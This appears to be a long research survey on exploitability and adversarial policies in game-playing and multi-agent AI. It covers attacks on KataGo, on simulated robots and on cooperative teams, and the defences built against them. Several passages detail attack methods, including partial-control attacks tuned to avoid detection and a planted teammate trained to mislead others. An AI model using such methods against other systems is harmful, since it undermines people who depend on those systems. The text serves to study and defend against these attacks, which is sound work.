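Calculating exploitability exactly means covering every possible situation in the game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, put the number of decision points at about $10^{160}$ for one form of poker and $10^{170}$ for Go. They instead froze a policy and trained an exploiter against it, which is an ordinary single-agent learning problem. The exploiter may miss the best response, so its winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. In Leduc hold'em, where the exact exploitability is known, an exploiter with a neural network found 86% of the exploitability of a player who moves at random.

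The bound can be very loose. Timbers and colleagues trained their own copy of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. In chess, their exploiter beat a version from early in training but none of the later versions. They suspect that it had no successes to learn from because it never won a game against the later versions. Failing to find a weakness in a policy is therefore poor evidence that it has none.

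*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Exploiters did well against an early version of the agent, but they won less as it gained more experience from self-play. The later versions may have had fewer weaknesses, or their weaknesses may only have been harder to find.

In games like chess and Go, exploitability is also a crude measure. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess player who loses to one clever line of play with a player who always resigns. Both lose every game to a best response, so both are as exploitable as possible. To tell such players apart, Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training an exploiter needs. This reflects how hard a weakness is to find, which matters a great deal to a real attacker.

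### Telling an attack from better play

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) propose a way to separate attacks from ordinary skill. They look for a cycle in which the attacker beats the victim, the victim beats some third player, and the third player beats the attacker. A generally stronger player would beat the third player too, so the cycle suggests that the attacker is exploiting a specific weakness. They also track how much compute the attacker uses, to exclude the trivial "attack" of training a copy of the victim for longer or letting it think longer about each move.

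The cycle is good evidence of a specific weakness but a poor definition of an attack. In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats another, so every move would count as an attack. Cycles also occur among ordinary players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counts three-player cycles in games from two online chess servers. A cycle is much stronger evidence if the attacker does far worse than the victim against everyone else. A beginner who regularly beats grandmasters has almost certainly found something unusual, while a grandmaster who has trouble with another grandmaster's style would be unremarkable.

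The criterion can also miss real attacks. A program might play excellent Go against everyone but switch to a known trick when it recognises a particular victim. It might never lose to the third player, so there would be no cycle, even though it would still beat the victim with the trick. One should therefore test the strategy that wins the games rather than the general strength of the player using it.

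Low cost doesn't determine whether a win counts as an attack either. KataGo, the Go program that Wang and colleagues attacked, beat two earlier programs after comparatively little training because its designer had found more efficient methods, which was progress in playing Go. Conversely, a wealthy attacker might spend more on finding a weakness than the victim's developer spent on training, and the result would still be an attack. The cost mainly indicates how many people could afford to carry it out.

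The right repair depends on why the victim loses. A victim that loses to better play needs to become stronger in general, but if the opponent has found a specific weakness, the developer needs to find and remove it. More training of the same kind may not help in that case. The most convincing evidence of an attack therefore comes from experiments that show why the victim loses.

### Robots that lose to an opponent on the ground

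Gleave and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2019 with simulated robots. They used four two-player games: a football penalty shoot-out, a game in which a runner tries to get past a blocker, and sumo wrestling between either human-shaped or four-legged robots. An earlier project had trained the victims for 680 to 1,360 million time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps against one frozen victim, to which it had black-box access. It received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw.

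In the runner game, the best adversary won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversary lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, yet the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary in the penalty shoot-out also stayed on the ground.

In sumo between humanoid robots, a robot that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its games while trying to tackle the adversary. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normal opponents won.

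Unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain these results. In the runner game and in sumo, opponents that moved at random or did nothing won less than 1% of games. But they won 30% to 50% of the penalty shoot-outs, so the victims in that game may have been fairly poor players.

To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent from it. They replaced the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. If the opponent had won by getting in the way, this would have made the runner's task harder.

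| Blocker | Runner that sees the blocker wins | Runner that cannot see it wins |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 53% | 22% |
| Adversary | 14% | 99% |

Seeing its opponent helps the runner against a normal player but badly hurts it against the adversary. The adversary therefore wins by affecting what the runner sees, and its body works like a misleading image. This is stronger evidence of an attack than a cycle between players, because changing only what the runner sees reverses the result.

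Gleave and colleagues also found that attacks worked much less well in sumo between four-legged robots than between human-shaped ones. They suggest that an attack's success depends on how many values the adversary controls in the victim's observations. The adversary's joint positions account for 15 values with four-legged robots and 24 with human-shaped ones. The comparison is only suggestive because four-legged robots are also harder to topple.

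These attacks may have worked only because the victims were weak. Simulated robots in 2019 walked clumsily, and a better-trained runner might have run past its opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore chose a victim far stronger than any human.

### Two ways to beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The opponent captures a group by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

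David Wu released KataGo in 2019. It learned Go mainly by playing against itself, and it was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses the network to explore how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans.

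The attackers had "gray-box" access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access. The attackers also assumed that the victim does not learn during the attack.

The adversary learned from games against frozen versions of KataGo. Its tree search predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, whereas a self-play program predicts its opponent's moves with its own network. To save computation, the adversary's predictions usually left out KataGo's own search.

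The adversary's network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against earlier, weaker versions, and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. For the second of their two attacks, they then gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits.

The first attack tricks KataGo into passing too early. The adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves scattered stones elsewhere, in areas KataGo seems to control. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the rules in use, an area that contains enemy stones doesn't count as territory, so the adversary wins with its corner. In 250 test games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. Its network predicted a win by about 135 points on average when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

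Human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them, so a Go player might dismiss this result as a technicality. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar weakness in their copy of AlphaZero, and they acknowledge that humans would have scored the game as a win for the program. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under essentially these rules, and that they had switched off its options for human-style play. KataGo therefore made a real mistake in the game it was playing, though we can learn little from the mistake about Go as people play it.

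KataGo also needed only 8 visits of search to reduce the adversary's win rate from over 99% to about 15%. When Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost every game.

Repeating the attack against this protected version produced a very different strategy. The new adversary first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group, joining its own stones into a large ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save its stones with simple moves that even a fairly new player might find, but it doesn't play them. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move.

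This "cyclic" attack does not depend on the rule about passing. It also works against KataGo in its original form:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Cyclic adversary's win rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last figure is uncertain, since with 50 games the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 58% and 84%. But 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so further search is hardly a practical defence. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits, each at its last chance to win. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

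Training the passing adversary took 20.4 days of work on a single V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The cyclic adversary took about 2,223 days, or 14%, although a version trained with 7.6% already won 94% of games against the protected KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Much of this computing went to running KataGo's own search in the training games. The cyclic adversary played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo.

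Both strategies are clearly attacks by Wang and colleagues' criterion. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat both adversaries. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at novice level. The adversary loses to amateurs even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

The comparison is slightly unfair, because the adversary used KataGo as its model of its human opponents. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of humans would have helped much, because the adversaries have trouble even against some other versions of KataGo.

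As the passing adversary's training continued, its win rate against an older, weaker version of KataGo fell to about 22%, while it won nearly every game against the latest version. A stronger Go player should find the weaker version easier to beat. The adversary was instead adapting to one victim at the expense of its play against others.

### From one program to others, and to people

The cyclic attack also works against Go programs other than KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Wang and colleagues expected both programs to be superhuman at these settings. These win rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat such programs, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

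People transferred the attack more successfully. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to play its strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the same Go server, a version of KataGo that an unrelated person had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. He used the same method to beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players later used it against several more programs.

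These games show that the programs evaluate ring-shaped groups incorrectly in general, since a person could not have reproduced an exact sequence of moves against programs that respond differently each time. They also show that limiting access to a program offers only modest protection, because an attacker can develop a strategy on an open program and then use it against a closed one whose network they cannot run.

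Pelrine's games also show the gap in the criterion. He is an expert, so many of the amateurs who beat the adversary would lose to him. A top professional could still complete the cycle, presumably beating Pelrine in normal play and losing to KataGo. But if a top professional learned the trick, it might be hard to find any human who could complete the cycle.

### Why self-play left these weaknesses

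Self-play seems to be a natural defence, because a program that practises against itself always faces an opponent that is trying to win. In theory, it can lead to an equilibrium. In fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the other's past play. In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many strategies, these averages converge to an equilibrium.

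Responding to the average of an opponent's past moves matters because rock-paper-scissors players who respond only to each other's latest move can cycle forever. Their average play over each full cycle is the equilibrium, but if a player settles on the last move of the cycle, an opponent can beat it every time.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain what simple self-play takes for granted. It assumes that a new version that beats the previous one also beats all earlier versions. This holds in a transitive game, where each agent $x$ has a rating $f(x)$ and the result of a match depends on the difference in ratings:

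$$\phi(x, y) = f(x) - f(y).$$

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between agents is the sum of a transitive part, which depends only on the difference between the agents' ratings, and a cyclic part, in which an agent's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others. Self-play improves an agent's rating, but in the cyclic part it may keep returning to earlier strategies without making progress.

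If a program beats 100 normal opponents and loses only to one very odd one, its rating will barely reflect the problem. The cyclic adversary in Go is such an opponent. It is a novice by every ordinary measure, so a comparison between strong players would never have included it. Balduzzi and colleagues similarly point out that an agent that seems to lose to everyone may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Many researchers expected cycles to matter little at the top of a game like Go, and Wang and colleagues cite *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) for the view that such games become more transitive as skill increases. That may be true among players who are all good at the game in the usual way, but it doesn't rule out a loss to an opponent like the cyclic adversary.

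But cycling during training does not fully explain KataGo's vulnerability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that self-play can cycle in games with hidden information, such as poker, but provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything. Go is a game of this latter kind. These proofs, however, assume an ideal learner that can find a best response across the whole game. A real program encounters only a tiny fraction of Go's roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions and must generalize to the rest from similar ones.

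Self-play also determines which positions the program trains on. It mostly produces games between two strong players, who rarely create large ring-shaped groups. When such a group does appear, both sides misjudge it in the same way. The attacking side evaluates the ring as safe and has no reason to surround it, so the defending side seldom loses because of its mistake. More games of the same kind will therefore do little to correct the error.

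Timbers and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the weakness in their copy of AlphaZero. They suspect that boards like the losing ones came up only at the very start of training, when the program still played badly, and that it had since lost the ability to predict how such games end.

Wu suspects that KataGo's error comes from how its network counts a group's liberties, by passing information along the stones from one end to the other. A ring has no end, so the network would keep going round and count the same liberties several times, making the group look very safe. Wu estimates that this method works on more than 99.9% of data from natural games. In a discussion of the blog post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he adds that KataGo solves comparable problems without a large ring but consistently fails when there is one.

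Experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. They broke a ring by recolouring or moving one or two stones, without changing the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the altered position very differently. Inside the network, the change was clearest in a few parts of one layer, which suggests where the error appears but doesn't prove how it arises.

The type of network may contribute, but it cannot be the only cause. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. According to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team later trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but that program was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack.

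Gleave and colleagues describe how self-play can settle in a local equilibrium because it improves a policy in small steps. In such an equilibrium, neither player gains from a small change to its policy, but a completely different policy would still win. An adversary that starts from random weights is not tied to normal play, so it can find such a policy. It can also succeed with far less training than the victim, because finding one weakness takes less training than removing them all.

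Self-play can produce strong players that are still exploitable. According to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), extensive self-play should reach superhuman level in Go and chess, given enough computing power and a large enough model, and KataGo did reach it. But a superhuman player only has to beat people who play normally, and its exploitability is zero only if no opponent can do better against it than the value of the game. KataGo's developers have trained it on ring-shaped groups since December 2022, which stopped the original adversary but not a retrained one.

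## Can a competitive agent be trained so that no opponent can exploit it?

In theory, a competitive agent can be trained this way in a two-player zero-sum game, because an equilibrium policy has zero exploitability. Training still has to find such a policy, and in a game as large as Go nobody can check directly whether it has. Some researchers try to repair a strong agent after an attacker has found a weakness, while others design training methods that aim for equilibrium from the start.

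### Three defences for Go

Go should be a favourable setting for testing defences, because the programs are extremely strong, an attacker can only make legal moves, and people can easily teach a novice how to stop the ring attack on KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each defended program, using the method that had produced the original attack.

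KataGo's developer had already introduced one of the defences. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games have started from hand-written positions with ring-shaped groups. Their share rose from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent as players found more variants. The resulting networks still lost to new attackers. In February 2024 the developer added positions from two of the new attacks, and Tseng and colleagues responded with an attacker that builds a larger, more elongated ring.

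The "gift" attack, one of the two, does not use a ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, so it has the information it needs to avoid the mistake.

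For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the victim and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Once the victim's win rate stopped rising, the attacker trained against the new victim. Each victim soon beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits per move, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But the attackers kept finding new versions of the ring that differed in size or in the stones inside. People hardly notice these differences and can defend against all the versions about equally well.

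The third defence was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The new program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. At 512 visits, it still lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

| Defended program | Victim's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
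| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network, gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network, ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 network, ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race, ring attack | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer, ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The original adversary had won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits, a higher rate than any ring attack in the table. Defending against an attack that no longer changes also takes little computing. Within the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. Even so, the last attacker used only 26% of the total computing that went into the final victim, and the gift attacker used 6% of its victim's.

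### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has become stronger since these tests. According to KataGo's training site, volunteers have contributed more than 95 million training games since 2020, and the strongest rated network is a large one released in April 2026. But the ratings come from games between KataGo's own networks, so they would not reveal a weakness that all of them share.

In the summer of 2026 the project also released networks based on transformers. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go game analysis, reports that they misread complicated fights less often, which is a gain in ordinary strength. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues suggests that a transformer doesn't remove the ring weakness by itself, although they do not rule out that a much deeper one would. They also mention a network, part convolutional and part transformer, that resisted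 ring positions better than a purely convolutional one but was still vulnerable. No one seems to have published results for attackers trained against the 2026 networks, so it is unclear whether these are safer.

The South Korean journalist 권 (2026) reports in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. Shin had a two-stone head start, which moves the value of the game in the human's favour, so even a program with zero exploitability could have lost. Kellin Pelrine's earlier win with the ring attack is much better evidence of a flaw, because he gave the program a nine-stone head start.

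### What a failed attack proves

The win rates in Go, like the winnings of any trained exploiter, give only lower bounds on exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take black equally often, the game has a value of 0 by symmetry, and an attacker with win rate $w$ earns $2w - 1$ on average. A win rate of 65% therefore means that the victim's exploitability at these settings is at least 0.30 out of a maximum of 1, and a win rate of 78% means that it is at least 0.56.

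By this measure, the 42% win rate against the arms-race victim doesn't show that the victim is exploitable. It corresponds to −0.16, and exploitability is never negative, since a copy of the victim would win 50% of the time. The result still reveals a serious flaw, because the attacker plays a weak strategy that should hardly ever beat a superhuman program. An attacker that could both play normal Go and set up rings might do much better than either this attacker or the copy.

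A failed attack can make a program look safer than it is. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker against the same victim, starting from an early version of the original adversary and without access to the victims from the intermediate rounds. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, where it stopped improving after the equivalent of 1,401 days on one graphics processor. The attacker from the ninth round won ten times as often as that against sixteen times as much search, but someone who had run only the weaker attack would probably have concluded that a little more search makes the program safe.

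### Training against a population

If self-play leaves gaps because the agent only ever meets itself, an obvious remedy is to add opponents. Czempin and Gleave tested a simple version of this idea. They created $n$ opponents with the same type of network and the same goal, which differed only in their random starting weights. Training then alternated between two steps:

1. Each opponent trains against the current agent, whose policy stays fixed.
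2. The agent trains against all the opponents, whose policies stay fixed.

Finally, the researchers froze the agent and trained new adversaries against it. A policy that performs well against many opponents should be closer to an equilibrium than one that exploits one opponent's habits.

The experiments used two small zero-sum games. In Laser Tag, players on a grid score by hitting each other with a beam. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to overtake agents that had trained for 25 million steps in ordinary self-play, although some of the agents resisted. Adversaries took longer to succeed against agents trained with populations of 20 to 80 opponents. Larger populations generally helped, but the results were noisy. In Simple Push, two players compete to be near a target, and only one of them knows which of two landmarks is the target. Training against a population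 also helped in this game, but using more than two opponents brought no significant further improvement.

The attack on Simple Push worked only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which the players could send each other any of 50 tokens. The tokens don't affect movement or reward, so a player could ignore them. But an agent trained by self-play evidently doesn't learn to do so reliably, and every additional input gives an opponent another way to confuse it.

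Population training with $n$ opponents takes $n+1$ times as much computing as self-play, or 81 times with 80 opponents, because all the agents train for the same number of steps. The experiments compare agents that each received the same amount of training, but they don't equalize total computing, so they don't show that a population is the best use of the extra computing. Opponents that differ only in their starting weights may also all miss the same strange strategy. More elaborate methods, such as policy-space response oracles, add new opponents deliberately, by repeatedly training a best response to a mixture of earlier policies. Tseng and colleagues suggest that such methods might discover the ring attack by themselves and train the agent to resist it.

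### Training an exploiter alongside the agent

Nash-DQN-Exploiter, a method in Zihan Ding's doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replaces the many opponents with one trained to find the agent's current mistakes. It builds on deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return that follows each action. In a two-player game, the estimate $Q(s, a, b)$ depends on both players' actions. For any state $s$, these estimates form a small table with the agent's actions as rows and the opponent's as columns, like the payoff table of rock-paper-scissors.

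The agent solves this table as a zero-sum game and plays the equilibrium mixture of its rows. When the players move from $s$ to $s'$ and the agent receives reward $r$, training moves the old estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \,\mathrm{val}\big(Q(s', \cdot, \cdot)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{val}$ is the equilibrium value of the table for the next state. Ordinary Q-learning would use the highest entry for the next state, which would amount to assuming that the opponent cooperates.

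Without an exploiter, the agent may rarely visit states where its estimates are wrong. A second network therefore estimates how well an opponent could do against the agent's current policy, and the exploiter plays the best response according to these estimates. Games between the agent and the exploiter supply the training data, so the agent encounters more of the situations where it loses.

The method has two limits. The agent has to repeatedly solve a table with one entry for each pair of actions, which would be about 130,000 entries for an empty Go board if both players moved at once. The exploiter, like any other trained attacker, can also miss a weakness.

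### Aiming at the equilibrium directly

A third family of methods changes the game slightly, penalising each player for moving away from a reference policy, so that ordinary learning no longer cycles. This "regularised" game has a single solution, and simple updates converge to it. But the solution is usually not an equilibrium of the original game, so the policy may still be exploitable. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier methods that deal with this by working in rounds, using each round's solution as the reference for the next.

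Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 point from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ, so at equilibrium both show heads half the time. Suppose that the first player starts with a reference of 90% heads and the second with 50%, and that each pays a penalty of twice the squared change in this probability. The solutions of the first four rounds are then:

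| Round | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Distance from equilibrium | Player 1's exploitability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 90% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.2 |

Yu and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information, the policies converge to an equilibrium, and the distance to an equilibrium, suitably measured, shrinks in every round. One player's exploitability can still rise for a while.

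The proof applies to a version that calculates its updates over the whole game. NashPG, the practical version, learns from sampled games with a neural network and has no such guarantee. In three small games, including the miniature poker game Leduc hold'em, it was about as exploitable as earlier sample-based methods, or less so. For Battleship and full-scale two-player Texas hold'em, Yu and colleagues report winnings in direct matches against other trained agents, and NashPG did as well or better. Those matches are weaker evidence of safety, since KataGo also beats nearly every normal opponent and can still be exploited.

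An earlier method of the same family, regularised Nash dynamics, mastered the board game Stratego, which has a far larger game tree than Go. But Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which the method did worse than standard learning methods on small games with hidden information. Evidently, a proof about the ideal algorithm is a poor predictor of how exploitable the trained network will be.

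### The price of safe play

Even a perfect equilibrium policy gives up winnings against weak opponents. Against the earlier rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time, equilibrium play earns nothing, while always choosing paper earns 0.25 per round but has an exploitability of 1.

An agent can compromise between the two. If it plays paper two thirds of the time, plays rock one third of the time and never plays scissors, it earns 0.167 per round, two thirds of the possible gain, with an exploitability of only one third. The choice of compromise matters, because an agent that plays paper two thirds of the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise earns the same 0.167 but has twice the exploitability, two thirds.

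Li and Huang find good compromises with a restricted response. The agent prepares for an imaginary opponent who follows a model of the real one with probability $p$ and is otherwise free to play as well as possible. With $p = 0$ the result is equilibrium play, and with $p = 1$ it is a full best response to the model. Their agent for Leduc hold'em works as follows:

1. It begins with equilibrium play and counts how often the opponent takes each action in similar situations.
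2. It treats a habit as real only if the whole confidence interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data.
3. It calculates a restricted response to this cautious model.
4. It plays the response only if its exact exploitability is within a fixed budget. Otherwise it tries a smaller $p$.

Because of the last step, a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings, but no opponent can push its expected loss per hand beyond the budget, even one that knows the agent's strategy and adapts to it. In Leduc hold'em, the agent's exploitability was 0.15 chips per hand. A comparison agent that used the same model but mixed full best responses with equilibrium play had an exploitability of 2.04, for the same reason as in rock-paper-scissors.

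Against 24 scripted opponents, the cautious agent eventually earned 6.2 times as much above the value of the game as a method that waits for proof of profit before exploiting. Li and Huang checked 36,000 hands in three small games against adversarial opponents and found no violation of the limit. In the largest game, however, the agent often saw too few hands to confirm any habit, so it kept to equilibrium play. The limit applies to each hand, so a limit of 0.15 chips still allows an expected loss of up to 120 chips over 800 hands.

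This guarantee depends on computing an exact best response, which is infeasible in Go or full-scale poker. A trained exploiter could replace this calculation, but it gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a strategy is, so it can't prove that the strategy is within the budget.

### Opponents under partial control

Equilibrium play prepares for an opponent that does its worst at every step, which is too pessimistic if an attacker controls the other agent only some of the time. In the partial-control model by Liu and colleagues, $\epsilon$ is the attacker's chance of controlling the hijacked agent at each step. If $\hat\pi_\alpha$ is that agent's normal policy, the most robust policy for the victim is the one that solves

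$$\max_{\pi_\nu} \min_{\pi_\alpha} V\big(\pi_\nu,\; (1-\epsilon)\hat\pi_\alpha + \epsilon\pi_\alpha\big),$$

where $V$ is the victim's expected return.

This is essentially the restricted response again, with $p = 1 - \epsilon$ and the agent's normal policy in place of the model. Suppose the other player in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, except that an attacker controls 10% of its moves. A victim that always plays paper earns at least $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ per round on average, whatever the attacker does, while equilibrium play earns 0.

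Partial control can also help the attacker by making the attack harder to notice. The robots that won by lying on the ground look odd even in a still picture. Liu and colleagues prove that if $\epsilon$ is small enough, the victim and the hijacked agent visit nearly the same states as usual, so an attacker can limit its interference to avoid detection. In simulated sumo, their limited attacks won as often as unrestricted ones but looked much more like normal play.

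Ordinary adversarial training can cycle endlessly. To avoid this and find the most robust victim, Liu and colleagues let the attacker learn much faster than the victim. The attacker then stays close to a best response to the victim's current policy, so each small step by the victim improves its worst case. They prove that this converges to the most robust policy overall, not just one that small changes cannot improve, and that the number of steps grows only polynomially.

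The evidence for the method with neural networks is experimental. In a three-card poker game and in simulated sumo, it trained more stably than self-play and ordinary adversarial training, and produced victims that were harder to exploit. The guarantee holds only for the assumed $\epsilon$ and normal policy. For example, the victim that always plays paper is safe against an attacker with 10% control but loses every round to one with full control.

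## How can one hostile teammate harm a cooperative team, and can the others guard against it?

Members of a fully cooperative team have no reason to harm one another, so an attacker inside the team must have a different goal. Researchers usually assume the worst case, in which the hostile member receives the negative of the team's reward, $-R$, while the others still maximise $R$. Someone may have hijacked this member or planted it in the team. A broken robot fits a similar model, although a random fault rarely does as much damage as a deliberate attack.

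Part of the loss is unavoidable. A team of ten with one hostile member has only nine working for it, so it would be weaker even if the tenth did nothing. The attacker does further damage by misleading the other nine.

### Why reliable partners make a team exploitable

In ordinary training, each agent learns to rely on teammates that share its reward. The resulting policy works well with loyal partners, but a hostile teammate can exploit that reliance.

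Training with loyal teammates also leaves agents unprepared for some situations, as self-play did for KataGo, and a hostile teammate can seek out those situations using only legal moves. More varied training would help prepare the agents, but they would still have reason to trust a loyal teammate.

If its teammates have stopped learning, the attacker can treat them as part of the environment and train with a standard single-agent method, as in a two-player game. But a team has several victims, and they react to each other as well as to the attacker.

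### Leading teammates to a bad outcome

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) designed an attack for this setting in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*. The name comes from the idea in social psychology that a minority can sometimes sway a majority. The attacker controls one agent but cannot choose which. It cannot alter what its teammates see, and it does not know their networks or rewards. It trains in a simulator, where it can observe the full state and receives a reward for doing harm. After training, its policy stays fixed and uses only its own observations. The attacker therefore needs little knowledge of its teammates' inner workings, but it still needs a good simulator in which to practise against them.

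The attacker first trains a network to predict each teammate's next action from the current state and everyone's current actions. It then needs a measure of its influence. An obvious candidate is mutual information, which measures how much the attacker's action $a^\alpha$ reveals about teammate $i$'s next action $a^i$:

$$I(a^\alpha; a^i) = H(a^i) - H(a^i \mid a^\alpha).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and every term takes the state and the teammates' current actions as given.

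Influence in either direction can raise this number. Someone walking in step with a crowd can predict its movement without leading it. Similarly, an attacker can lower the second term by fitting in with its teammates. Li and colleagues therefore drop that term and keep the first, which they interpret as one-way influence from the attacker to the team.

Making teammates behave differently is not enough, since many changes do little harm. A second learner, the "targeted adversarial oracle", therefore proposes an action for each teammate at each step. It learns by trial and error which combinations lead to the worst outcome for the team in the long run. The attacker's training reward becomes

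$$r_t = r^\alpha_t + \lambda I_t,$$

where $r^\alpha_t$ rewards harm to the team, $I_t$ measures how close the teammates' predicted actions come to the proposed ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this influence. The oracle is needed only during training.

In one StarCraft battle between ten soldiers and eleven enemies, the attack made the team split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times, so the first group faced the enemy's full fire alone. The soldiers also spread their shots over many enemies instead of killing them one by one. Either mistake by a single soldier would matter little, but the combined mistakes lost the battle. The oracle gave definite targets to soldiers that were easy to influence. For a soldier that was harder to influence, it mostly tried to prevent that soldier from taking the best action.

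The researchers also tested the attack on ten small wheeled robots whose task was to gather in one place. They ran each attack ten times, and theirs scored significantly higher than four rival attacks. The attacker's score was the distance between the robots, so it could raise its score somewhat just by driving away. The rival attackers did this, and the other nine robots gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one robot left the main group and followed the attacker. This is evidence that the attack can influence teammates outside a simulator, though most of the team still completed its task.

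In simulation, the attack beat rival attacks in ten of twelve tasks. Six of the twelve tasks were StarCraft battles. In the other six, several agents each controlled some of the joints of one simulated body, which had to move as fast as possible. An attacker that controls a joint can slow the body directly, so these tasks are weaker evidence of how well it misleads others. The comparison was also only between attacks, so it does not measure how much worse a hostile member is than an idle one.

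Further tests support the idea of one-way influence. When the researchers put the second term back into the measure, the attack became weaker. In one of the joint-control tasks, it did worse than Gleave and colleagues' 2019 method, which ignores influence. But giving influence more weight did not always help, partly because errors in the predicted actions then mattered more.

### Traitors added to a StarCraft team

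Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *CuDA2*, used a different design that comes closer to separating the harm a traitor does from the harm of losing a teammate. They trained a team of six soldiers against six enemies and a team of eight against eight, then froze these policies and added one, two or three traitors. All the original soldiers were still on the team, so losing a member could not explain any drop in the win rate.

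The traitors cannot shoot their teammates, but they can bump into them and push them out of formation. Each traitor's reward is the negative of the team's. With this reward alone, the traitors mostly learned to run away, probably because the reward rarely shows which of a traitor's moves made the team lose.

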